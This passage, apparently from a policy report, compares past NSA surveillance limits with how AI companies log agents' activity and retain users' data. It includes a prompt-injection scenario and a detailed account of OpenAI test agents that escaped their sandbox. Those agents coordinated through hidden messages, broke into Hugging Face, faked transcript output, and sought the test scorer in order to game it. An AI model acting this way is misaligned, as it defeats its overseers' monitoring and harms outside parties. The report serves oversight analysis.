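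In March 2017, the government proposed to end "about" collection, and Collyer approved the change on April 26. In a statement two days later, NSA (2017) cited privacy, technical constraints and difficulties in implementation, among other reasons. Under the new rules, NSA could collect only upstream messages to or from a target, and could keep a bundle only if the target was a party to every message in it. It also agreed to delete upstream internet data collected on or before March 17, 2017 from its main databases, which could take up to a year. It could keep intelligence reports and transcripts based on the deleted messages, and anything it needed to preserve for a lawsuit.

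With this change, Collyer lifted the ban on searching upstream data for known Americans. NSA still had to approve each search term in advance and record why it was likely to produce foreign intelligence. The table compares the rules before and after the two rulings.

| Rule for upstream data | Before October 31, 2011 | October 31, 2011, to early 2017 | After the 2017 ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages collected | To, from or about a target, plus others in the same bundle | The same | Only to or from a target |
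| Normal retention | Five years | Two years | Two years |
| Searches for known Americans | Barred | Barred, but analysts broke the rule | Allowed with internal approval |

The court and NSA first tightened the limits on keeping and using the bundles, then narrowed what NSA collected when the use limit failed. But Americans who wrote to a foreign target lost some protection in 2017, because NSA still collected their messages and could now search them using the Americans' names.

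### Telephone records

The telephone program began in May 2006, when the court allowed NSA to collect records of Americans' calls in bulk from phone companies and store them itself. The records did not include the content of the conversations. As with the internet data, analysts were supposed to search only from identifiers with a suspected link to terrorism. In his 2011 ruling, Bates noted that NSA had routinely broken this rule. The court did not learn of the problem until early 2009, and concluded that March that the rule had "never functioned effectively."

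The government corrected some of its search practices but kept the database. The program ended only after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed it in 2013. Landau and Lubin (2020) write in *Examining the Anomalies, Explaining the Value* that the intelligence agencies had largely not expected such a strong public reaction. In January 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, concluded that existing law did not provide an adequate basis for the program, which the surveillance court had been approving for more than seven years.

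The USA Freedom Act of 2015 banned bulk collection under the provision NSA had used, and the agency stopped late that year. Phone companies now kept the records, and NSA needed a court order to request those connected to a particular suspect. A request could extend up to two steps from the suspect, to the suspect's contacts and their contacts. This was narrower than collecting everyone's records, but if each number had 100 contacts, one request could still cover about 10,000 numbers.

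The law replaced NSA's internal limit on using the records with a limit on which records it received, which depended on the phone companies. This limit failed too. NSA analysts noticed irregularities in the data and found that the companies had sent some records the agency was not allowed to have. NSA could not separate these from the rest, so on June 28, 2018, it announced that it was deleting all the call records it had acquired under the program since 2015. The mistake had gone uncorrected for up to two and a half years. Having a company do the filtering, as James Dempsey had wanted for Carnivore and as Congress required for wiretaps, did not guarantee that the filter was accurate.

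The program was active when PCLOB began reviewing it, but NSA later suspended it. In a letter to senators dated August 14, 2019, which PCLOB quotes, the director of national intelligence confirmed that the agency had stopped and had deleted the records. Klein added in *Statement of Chairman Adam Klein* that NSA had decommissioned the equipment it used to gather them.

Cheap storage may help explain why FBI agents recorded whole links, but NSA still deleted years of data and ended two of these programs. The pressure to narrow them came from different sources. The surveillance court could withhold its approval of upstream collection, while the bulk telephone program survived the court's criticism and ended only after a leak and a new law. NSA itself then abandoned the replacement. Decommissioning the equipment made the replacement harder to revive, because a rule change alone could not restart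 it.

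## 2023–2026: what is recorded of AI agents' network activity, and what is promised

Carnivore could read email off a cable because most email then traveled unencrypted. Most web traffic is now encrypted, so a tap would show which computers are communicating, when and how much, but not what they send. Readable records of an AI agent's work come from companies that handle the data before encryption or after decryption. Several companies may record the same task, and each makes its own promises about what it keeps.

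### Five places to record an agent

In the earlier example, Adam asks an agent to move a medical appointment and tell a colleague he will be out. The company that runs the model usually sees the most, because the model needs Adam's instruction, the results of the inbox search and the contents of any web page to choose its next step. Encryption protects this material on its way to that company, but it must be decrypted before the model can use it, and another company may do this. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests that business customers send to its dedicated US or European addresses, and the decryption happens within that region.

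The software that runs the agent reads each tool call before encryption, including calls that send nothing to any website, such as opening a local file. If this software runs on Adam's laptop, the model provider sees only the results that the software sends back.

An employer can add a gateway that decrypts staff traffic, inspects it and re-encrypts it. The employer first installs its own certificate on staff computers so that they accept the gateway in place of the real website. The gateway can then read pages and messages, unless a program rejects the certificate. But if Adam's agent runs in the provider's cloud, its visits to the clinic's website don't cross his employer's network.

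The clinic sees Adam's login and the new appointment, but not the email to his colleague. It also keeps its own records, which the model provider does not control. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns customers in *API and data retention* that website publishers may keep the addresses of pages Claude fetches. OpenAI gives a similar warning about outside tools that customers connect to its models.

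The ISP sees the least. It can record IP addresses, times and amounts of data, and often the name of the website, which many programs still send unencrypted when they open a connection. Download sizes can also reveal which page somebody read, as Bellovin and his colleagues pointed out about Carnivore. If the agent runs in the cloud, though, Adam's ISP sees only his connection to the model provider, so a tap on his home connection would reveal very little about what the agent did. A carrier near the data center sees traffic to the clinic but can't easily link it to Adam.

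### A list, a log and a full recording

If a task involves 200 web requests that return an average of 2 MB each, a full recording takes up 400 MB. A list of destinations, at 200 bytes a line, takes up 40 KB, or one ten-thousandth as much. A tool-call log takes up 400 KB if each request needs one tool call and each entry is 2 KB.

Suppose one of those pages contains hidden instructions to forward Adam's mail to a stranger, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent follows them and sends the stranger Beth's note about her sister's illness. The table shows what an investigator could learn afterwards.

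| Record | Size | Did Beth's note go out? | Why did the agent send it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination list | 40 KB | Unclear, because it shows only that the agent used the mail service | Unclear, though an unfamiliar website may be a clue |
| Tool-call log | 400 KB | Clear if the log includes the email's text | Clear only if the log also includes the page the agent read |
| Full recording, decrypted | 400 MB | Clear | Probably clear, because the hidden text is in the recording |
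| Full recording, still encrypted | 400 MB | Unclear | Unclear |

The destination list could still show that the agent never contacted a certain site, or that it started contacting hundreds of new ones overnight. A full recording is much more useful for investigating a single failure, but it would also contain everything else the inbox search returned. Even a decrypted recording leaves out Adam's instruction and any files the agent opened on his laptop if it covers only traffic to websites.

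Companies would save little money by storing only the list. At 3 cents a gigabyte, disk space for the full recording of one task costs just over one cent. A company that ran 1,000 such tasks a day could store a year of full recordings on about $4,400 worth of disks.

Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes a log of the middle kind. Elastic, a search and security software company, had given hundreds of its developers a coding agent called Cursor and then realized it had no record of what the agent did. It wrote a short script that Cursor runs whenever it uses a tool. In the first two months, the script recorded more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines. File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one. A list of websites would have missed most of those reads, because a coding agent mainly reads files on the developer's computer.

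Elastic's script records the command, the file path and the tool's name, but not file contents, prompts or the model's responses. Elastic told staff what the script would collect before installing it everywhere, and only a small team can search the log. A developer with administrator rights can switch the script off or edit the log before it leaves the laptop.

Elastic's capture limit is also weaker than it sounds. A command can itself contain content, such as a password or the text of a message. Each log entry also has a "raw" field holding the data that Cursor supplied about the event. Elastic considered it an advantage that this field picked up new kinds of data as soon as Cursor supplied them. If Cursor began to include message text, the script might record it before anyone at Elastic had decided to. A supplier's software update could therefore widen what is captured, whereas an FBI agent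 had to change a setting to widen Carnivore's filter.

Other logging products let the customer choose what to record. Grafana Labs' *Data handling and privacy* explains that the company's add-ons for coding agents by default send only the model's name, the tools' names, timing and the amount of text processed. If a user changes one setting to "full," the add-ons also send conversations and tool results. Grafana Labs keeps the data for 30 days by default, and customers can ask for anything from 14 days to a year.

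OpenAI made almost the opposite choice from Elastic's with ChatGPT agent, a web-browsing product it has since withdrawn. The compliance logs it gave employers included the user's conversation but not the agent's individual actions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. An employer could have read what Adam asked for but not checked which websites the agent used. These logs protected Adam less than Elastic's method and would have been less useful after a prompt injection.

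### Proposals for making agents visible

Researchers were proposing records of this kind before agents were in wide use. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues assessed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier shows anyone dealing with an agent that an AI is involved, and possibly which one. Unlike a watermark on an image or text, it also covers the agent's use of outside tools and services. The paper also examined ways to use monitoring and logs to follow interactions among several agents and trace effects that appear late or spread widely. It outlined more and less intrusive versions of each measure.

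The paper also discusses what these measures would mean for privacy and the concentration of power. The two problems are connected, because a company that logs millions of agents for safety also gets a detailed record of its customers' work, purchases and correspondence. If a few companies run most of the agents, they will know a great deal about everybody else, including their competitors.

Identifiers pose less of this risk than logs do. With an identifier, the clinic could learn that an agent had moved the appointment, and whom to contact if it misbehaved, without anyone storing Adam's inbox. But if the agent used the same identifier everywhere, websites could combine their records to track Adam.

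*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommended that governments support identifiers that name the accountable developer and produce data that outside researchers can analyze. It was more cautious about logs, noting that researchers had protected privacy by giving agents test tasks, although new techniques might make it possible to monitor real ones. Test tasks keep people's mail out of the log, but they will miss failures that arise only in real inboxes, much as the laboratory tests of Carnivore could not reproduce the variety of real networks.

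*Governing AI Agents* (2025) pointed out that developers can design AI agents to write detailed records automatically, which makes them in some ways easier to check than people who act on someone's behalf. But agents work too fast, and on too large a scale, for traditional oversight. The article cited Shavit and colleagues' suggestion that an agent's written reasoning could run to thousands of words for a single action. Nobody can read that much for every task, so companies that keep full logs will need software to search them. This makes the use limit more important, because staff who can search the logs for signs of misbehavior can also search them for Beth's name.

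### Zero data retention and its exceptions

By default, OpenAI logs what business customers send to its models through its API, the interface that other software uses, along with the models' responses. It uses these logs to detect abuse and keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if keeping them is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. Since March 1, 2023, it has not trained models on this data unless the customer agreed.

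Some customers can get a stricter promise, zero data retention, under which the provider does not store their inputs and outputs after processing them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) calls this "a clear promise" to eligible customers, and Anthropic makes a similar one. Despite its name, zero data retention works like a capture limit, because the provider's computers process everything but save no lasting record, as Carnivore did with strangers' packets. A few features need brief copies. For example, if a customer runs a request in the background, OpenAI stores the response for about ten minutes so the customer's software can collect it.

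The promise mostly does not cover agents that the providers host. OpenAI lists the agent section of its API as ineligible and keeps the agents' stored data until the customer deletes it. Anthropic does the same with transcripts from Claude Managed Agents, its hosted service, unless customers host the agents and store the transcripts themselves. The exclusion has a practical reason, since an agent that works for hours has to save its progress somewhere, but it means customers cannot get the strongest promise for some of the most revealing records.

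A customer can also lose the promised protection by accident. If a company with zero data retention uses an ineligible feature, Anthropic lets the request through and treats it as the customer's choice. For companies that handle US medical records under a separate arrangement, Anthropic's API rejects most requests that the arrangement does not cover. Anthropic could presumably do the same for customers with zero data retention. Carnivore's reviewers recommended a similar safeguard, that the device refuse to record without a filter.

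Anthropic does not normally offer zero data retention for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models and which include Claude Fable 5.2, but it can authorize exceptions. It keeps these models' inputs and outputs for at least 30 days, then deletes them automatically unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. A customer can allow retention in one workspace and keep zero data retention in the others. Anthropic says the change applies only to new requests, so it does not expose anything the customer sent under zero data retention. CX Today reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic relaxed the requirement for Fable 5.1 in September 2026 while it prepared a system to store the data in the customer's own cloud.

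OpenAI reserved a similar power in a different way. It can make particular models ineligible for zero data retention for particular customers by giving written notice. It may then store those customers' content in encrypted form and bar staff from reading it unless the law requires them to. To investigate or prevent what it calls severe risk activity, it may instead keep content that its automated classifiers flag and let staff read it.

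Anthropic may keep flagged sessions for up to two years, even for a customer with zero data retention. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which the law requires it to report. Under these exceptions, what a provider keeps depends partly on a classifier. If the classifier wrongly flags a security researcher's work as an attack, the provider may keep the material the researcher most wanted to protect.

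OpenAI reasonably argues for keeping more data because some risks become visible only across several interactions, as when an agent keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. A safety check that looks at each exchange separately and keeps no record of it could miss this. OpenAI is testing a system meant to find such patterns without showing customers' content to its staff.

A provider's promise covers only that provider. According to the thread *Question about Claude Fable 5 retention and impact on other models* on the forum of Cursor, a coding tool, Cursor's privacy mode did not stop Anthropic from keeping Fable 5 requests for 30 days. If a company gets Claude through Amazon Bedrock or the version that Google manages on its cloud, Anthropic refers it to Amazon's or Google's terms. The 30-day retention requirement for Covered Models still applies there, but the data stay in the cloud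 company's systems.

### Agents connected to email and shopping accounts

The terms for business customers are written for people who read them and choose the settings, which most users of personal agents will not do. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes dots as always-on agents, each with its own computer, that work across whatever apps the user connects. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2, 2026) describes one dot that finds a $300 price drop on a television its owner recently bought and starts a refund request once the owner approves, and another that detects an unexpected increase in an internet bill.

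To do this, a dot has to look at receipts and bills before its owner asks a question. Adam's request to move an appointment had a clear end, so a company could delete the record once the task was over. A dot's responsibilities are ongoing, and it may need last month's receipts next week, so it is harder to say when it no longer needs a record.

ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI product that could use email and shopping sites, took screenshots of its browser so that the model could see web pages. Under the product's terms, OpenAI kept the screenshots and browsing history until the user deleted the chat, and then had up to 90 days to remove them from its systems. For ordinary chats, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal obligations. *ChatGPT Data Privacy*, by the consultancy DataNorth, lists 90 days for the cloud browser that ChatGPT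 now uses.

ChatGPT agent also had one good limit on what it captured. When a website asked for a password, the user could take over the browser, and the product took no screenshots until the user handed it back, so there was no screenshot of the password to delete later. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that the current browser has a secure sign-in form. Neither measure covers what the agent reads after it has signed in.

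Authorized staff and contractors may read content from OpenAI's consumer services to investigate abuse or security incidents, help users, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve models. OpenAI limits this access to people who need it and logs each instance. The same rules presumably apply to dots, which are part of ChatGPT. Anthropic goes further by recording each time its reviewers open data retained for its most capable models in a log they cannot alter, and eligible organizations can get audit logs of that access. Carnivore had nothing comparable, and its users shared a single login.

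OpenAI also asks users not to enter sensitive information that they would not want anyone to review. Someone typing into a chat window can follow this advice, but it is much less useful to Adam once he has connected his inbox, because he cannot remove Beth's note before the agent finds it. OpenAI keeps chats until the user deletes them, which gives Adam some control but Beth none.

### Which promises limit what a company records

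The table sorts the main promises by the kind of limit they set.

| Promise | Kind of limit | Main exception or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Capture | Excludes most hosted agents and some flagged content |
| No screenshots while the user controls the browser (OpenAI, product withdrawn) | Capture | Covered only the moments when the user was in control |
| No prompts or file contents in the log (Elastic) | Capture | Commands can contain content, and the script picks up new kinds of data automatically |
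| Deletion of abuse logs within 30 days (OpenAI) | Retention | Law, or protection from harm |
| Agent transcripts kept until the customer deletes them (Anthropic) | Retention | No automatic end |
| Staff access for listed reasons (OpenAI) | Use | "Legal matters" is a broad category |
| No training on API data by default (OpenAI) | Use | The customer can agree to it |

Hosted agents depend mainly on retention and use limits. A company can loosen these limits for data it already holds, and outsiders cannot easily check whether it obeys them. A customer who wants a capture limit generally has to run the agent on its own machines and send the model provider only individual requests. A large company can do that, but most people who use a dot cannot.

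A provider's deletion promise also does not bind its customers. OpenAI keeps its business customers' compliance logs for 30 days, and advises any business that wants them for longer to download them continuously. Anthropic stores compliance transcripts of sessions run on employees' own computers for six years, unless the organization sets a shorter period or has zero data retention for those sessions. Slack lists a minimum retention period of 90 days for OpenAI's agents on its workplace messaging service, so an employer could not choose to delete everything after a week.

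Microsoft encourages its customers to keep even more. Its *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* advises security teams to record prompts and responses and combine them with logs from a network gateway. It calls the default 30-day retention period "insufficient" for most investigations, recommends keeping the data readily searchable for 90 to 180 days, and notes that customers can store it for up to 12 years. There is a sound reason for this, since a company may not discover for three months that an attacker has taken over one of its agents. But if Adam's employer follows this advice, it could still have Beth's note years after the model provider has deleted its copy.

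## 2025–2026: events that widened or narrowed the keeping of AI records

Some of the promises companies now make about AI records are only months old. In 2025, a court made OpenAI keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, and Anthropic began keeping some users' data for longer. Anthropic changed its terms again in 2026, while OpenAI continued to offer zero data retention. The EU AI Act, a 2024 law, sets a minimum time for keeping some logs, but that requirement does not yet apply. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, which gave investigators a strong reason to want complete records. The table lists the main decisions about how long to keep data.

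| Decision | Limit before | Limit after | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025: a US court orders OpenAI to keep deleted chats | Erased after 30 days | Kept until further order | Yes for new chats, in September 2025 |
| August 2025: Anthropic changes its consumer terms | 30 days | Five years for users who allow training | No |
| June 2026: Anthropic requires retention for its most capable models | Nothing stored for customers with zero data retention | 30 days | Partly, from September 2026 |
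| August 2026: OpenAI reaffirms zero data retention for its most capable models | Nothing stored for eligible customers | The same | No change to reverse |
| EU AI Act: log duties for high-risk systems | No general minimum | At least six months | No, but postponed |

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they infringed its copyright by training AI models on its articles. The Times and other publishers wanted users' chats as possible evidence, but OpenAI normally erased deleted chats after 30 days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts retaining all ChatGPT user data*.

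On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all "output log data" that it would otherwise delete, and to store it separately, until further notice. The order, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), covered even data that a user had asked OpenAI to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete. An earlier hearing had focused on the many billions of chats OpenAI still had, but a letter from the publishers suggested to her that the number of deleted chats was also significant.

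Three days after OpenAI asked her to reconsider the order, Wang (2025) refused in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, but left the company free to ask again. On June 3, in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), OpenAI objected that the order ignored the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of users and that no evidence justified its breadth. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on June 26, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025).

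The order covered users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most companies that used OpenAI's API, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. The software developer Simon Willison thought this put OpenAI at a massive competitive disadvantage, because paying API customers might move to a provider whose promises the order did not override.

OpenAI stores Enterprise and Edu chats, so those customers were exempt only because of the order's scope, which a court could widen. Customers with zero data retention were exempt because there was no log to preserve, and a legal hold cannot recover text that a company never stored.

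Suppose Adam had pasted Beth's note about her sister into ChatGPT to get help with a reply, then deleted the chat on June 1, 2025. OpenAI would normally have erased it by July 1. Under the order, OpenAI would have had to keep it until at least September 26, even though Adam had followed OpenAI's terms and Beth was not a user.

In the Carnivore cases, the court order made the monitoring narrow by naming a target and setting an end date, and the FBI promised to fit its filter to those terms. Wang's order named no users and had no end date. Like EarthLink in 2000, OpenAI went to court because it thought an order would cover too many of its customers' communications. But EarthLink feared that the government would see the data, whereas Wang's order only required OpenAI to keep them. Storing the data separately also partly limited how they could be used.

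Wang had a real problem to solve, because nobody can examine erased evidence. Still, the publishers did not need every deleted chat to learn whether ChatGPT often reproduced their articles. A random sample of the chats due for deletion would probably have been enough, while letting most users' deletions go ahead.

### How the order ended

The two sides agreed to end OpenAI's continuing duty to keep new chats, as set out in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated October 9. In an October update to *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the duty had ended on September 26, after about four and a half months. OpenAI could then resume deleting new chats on its usual schedule.

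OpenAI wrote that the Times was still demanding a specific set of user data that the company had already kept, from April to September 2025. The April date presumably reflects the 30-day delay, since a chat deleted in mid-April was still on OpenAI's computers when Wang issued her order. OpenAI no longer had to keep any conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, but it might have to wait for the court before deleting saved chats from the United States.

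The parties also fought over how many chats the publishers could examine. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. According to Republic World's *OpenAI vs. New York Times*, the Times rejected this and wanted chats from 120 million users, though that figure probably referred to chats rather than people. The publishers later asked for the whole sample, and OpenAI then proposed to search it themselves and hand over only the relevant chats. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

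OpenAI's proposal resembled a filter, while the order resembled a full-pipe recording of a small part of the traffic. The publishers had good reason to distrust a filter run by their opponent. But removing names and email addresses from a chat does not make it anonymous if, like Beth's note, it describes a family's circumstances in detail. Ending the preservation order did not protect the people whose chats were in the sample, because those chats dated from between 2022 and 2024, before the order, and OpenAI had routinely kept them.

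### Anthropic keeps more, then gives some control back

In August 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the preservation order, Anthropic asked users on its consumer plans, including those who used its coding agent Claude Code, whether it could train models on their chats and coding sessions. For those who agreed, it raised the retention period from 30 days to five years. The longer period applied only to new or resumed chats, and business customers kept their existing terms.

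Anthropic asked for users' consent before widening its records, and those who refused kept the 30-day period. But the consent switch was already on when users saw it, and some probably accepted without noticing. If Adam allowed training and his coding agent read a file containing Beth's messages, his choice applied to her words too, and she had no switch to turn off.

Anthropic's next change affected customers with its strictest promise, zero data retention. In May 2026, qualified businesses could still get that promise for Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Zero data retention*. From June 9, Anthropic required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even for customers with the promise. Consumer plans did not change, because Anthropic already kept those users' inputs and outputs.

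Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gave examples of attacks that the company could not detect by examining one request at a time. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. Espionage and data extortion may show up only when software compares many requests. They are a better argument for keeping records for 30 days than jailbreaking is, since hundreds of near-identical requests could reveal a jailbreaking attempt within hours.

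Anthropic knew that requiring data logs might lose it business. In a risk report quoted in August by Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it predicted that the decision would be "unpopular with customers" and especially risky if competitors did not follow.

OpenAI, by contrast, announced on August 19 that it would continue to offer zero data retention for its most capable models. It was testing a system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests while the content stays either on infrastructure the customer controls or on OpenAI's computers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. The software sends OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem, unless the customer decides to share more.

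In September, Anthropic announced something similar in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a system that lets a business store the monitoring data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software analyzes a rolling window of traffic for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials, and alerts the customer's staff. No Anthropic employee has to review the content. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

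Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, and its discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider systemically important. Many of them, especially in regulated industries, had struggled to use models that required retention. Their objections, and OpenAI's decision to keep its promise, probably explain why Anthropic partly reversed itself within about three months. Consumers, who could not bargain in this way, got no comparable change to the five-year period.

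The reversal did not restore the old limit, because the new system's software still needs a record to compare requests, although the customer holds it. Someone suing the customer could ask a court to order that record preserved. The customer's staff also review their own organization's alerts, which recalls EPIC's objection that the FBI would be checking itself. This review works well for stolen credentials, because the customer is the victim, but less well if the customer is responsible for the misuse.

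Anthropic still applies the underlying rule to new models. It added Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to the list on November 9, 2026, according to its *Covered Models*. Anthropic now calls the original arrangement "legacy" zero data retention and lists the new system beside it.

### Europe's minimum for logs

Anthropic made these changes by choice, but the EU AI Act will require some companies to keep logs. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the companies that provide these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of organizations that use the systems.

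The Act defines "high-risk" largely by a system's purpose, such as screening job applicants, assessing credit or grading students. The definition would probably cover an agent that Adam's employer used to reject job applicants, but probably not one that moves his medical appointment. An applicant who complained to the employer four months later could therefore expect a log to exist.

The Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs but is much less exact about what they must contain. The logged events must help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation. For most systems, the Act does not specify whether a log must include full conversations or only times, actions and errors. It is more specific about certain systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Their logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system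 searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result.

By contrast, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and gives people a right to have it erased in some circumstances. A legal duty to keep a log is a valid reason to refuse erasure, so a company could normally keep a required log for six months. After that, it would need another reason. The AI Act lets other laws, especially data-protection law, change the six-month minimum. The safest way to satisfy both laws is to record fewer personal details, as Elastic tried to do by leaving prompts and file contents out of its log.

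The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The start date now appears to be December 2, 2027, for most such systems and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even if the duties had already applied, they would not have covered the most important AI logs of 2026. The Act exempts most research and testing that a company does before it puts a system on the market, and OpenAI was testing its agents when they attacked Hugging Face.

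### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On July 16, 2026, the company reported in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an "autonomous AI agent system" had broken into part of its infrastructure. It did not yet know whose agents they were.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a particular vulnerability. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could install software from an internal store called Artifactory. They found they could also use it to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

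OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Its responders had found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. The two companies made the connection by comparing what the agents had taken and the names of the computers and accounts involved.

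METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, then investigated with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Three people worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The investigators relied mainly on two sets of records. One was a copy OpenAI made on July 20 of the part of Artifactory that the agents had used as their message board. It held about 20 million entries. Agents had begun their messages with "zz" so they would appear first in a reverse-alphabetical list, which helped the investigators pick out 1.2 million relevant entries. Many were fragments of larger files, and reassembling them produced more than 70,000 messages and files.

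The other set contained about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including their tool calls and chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). To check whether the set was complete, METR randomly sampled 100 messages and looked for the agents that had written them. It concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant messages, though parts of many transcripts were missing.

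### What a narrower record would have lost

A list of destinations would have shown agents connecting to Artifactory, which they had permission to use, but given little sign that they were talking to one another. The agents wrote their messages into folder names, so a log of full web addresses would have captured much of the conversation, while a log of IP addresses would have captured none of it. The pen/trap rules depend on separating addresses from content, but here the addresses contained the agents' messages.

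OpenAI could instead have recorded only activity that looked like an attack on Hugging Face. The first set of transcripts it gave METR during the investigation was similarly narrow. OpenAI had searched for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face or of the vulnerabilities the agents used, and found about 285 transcripts. A later search for any agent that had interacted with the message board produced 1,196. The first set was about a fifth of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR eventually reviewed, and METR wrote that the additional data substantially deepened its understanding.

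This comparison is limited because OpenAI already knew about the attack when it chose the first search terms. Someone setting a filter on July 7 would not have known to include those terms. But OpenAI could run the second search only because it had kept the transcripts that the first one left out. A capture filter would have permanently discarded those transcripts, as Carnivore discarded packets.

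A log of tool calls without reasoning would also have been unreliable, because some agents learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL," but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST." In its reasoning just afterwards, the agent noted that the trick had worked. The cases METR found were small and obvious, and it could not rule out better-hidden ones.

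The reasoning also helped to explain why the agents attacked. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's investigation indicated they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI's software scored the test, so that they could fool it. Many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the answers would not stop an agent looking for the scoring method.

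A 30-day retention limit would have removed the early history. An agent left the first message in Artifactory, asking others for a missing file, on May 12, 69 days before OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. Because OpenAI had kept old training runs, it could search millions of them and find that agents had increasingly shared information they were not supposed to share.

### What the complete records could not do

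Keeping these records did not prevent the attack. On June 27, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents using Artifactory as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. The responders took it offline, preserved its storage and put a rebuilt version into use. OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7, and agents were using a new message board the next day.

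OpenAI wrote that its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on employees' use of coding agents rather than on research runs like these. It also estimated that the monitoring it had since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it knowing what to look for. By late October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described several layers of monitoring for the company's internal runs. This monitoring is separate from its promises about customers' data.

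The records were also too large for people to read, so METR had AI agents analyze them, using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR found errors in those pages and expected that it had missed others. It also worried that the model doing the analysis was too charitable to the agents under review, some of which were copies of the same model.

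The records were also not entirely safe from the agents, which had administrator access to the computers that ran Artifactory by July 19, the day before OpenAI copied the message board. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had changed the messages significantly but could not rule it out, which makes the messages weaker evidence of what the agents did. Carnivore had a similar weakness, since anyone who used it could alter the collected data and hide the change.

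The attack is strong evidence for keeping full records of tests on powerful agents, but weaker evidence for keeping them on agents like Adam's. ExploitGym tasks didn't include anyone's inbox, so OpenAI could store every word of an agent's work with little harm to anyone's privacy. The main exception was the data the agents stole, including credentials and private data from Hugging Face, which may now be in the transcripts.

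### Investigations by the states

Soon after the attack, fifteen Republican state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve evidence of the incident, according to Park. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* confirms that the group also wanted the company to explain itself. Alabama's attorney general, one of the fifteen, announced a subpoena on August 24 in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

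A company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence, so the letter from state officials had some of the effect of a legal hold, even though it was not a court order. The letter was much narrower than Wang's 2025 order because it concerned one incident rather than the deleted chats of most ChatGPT users.

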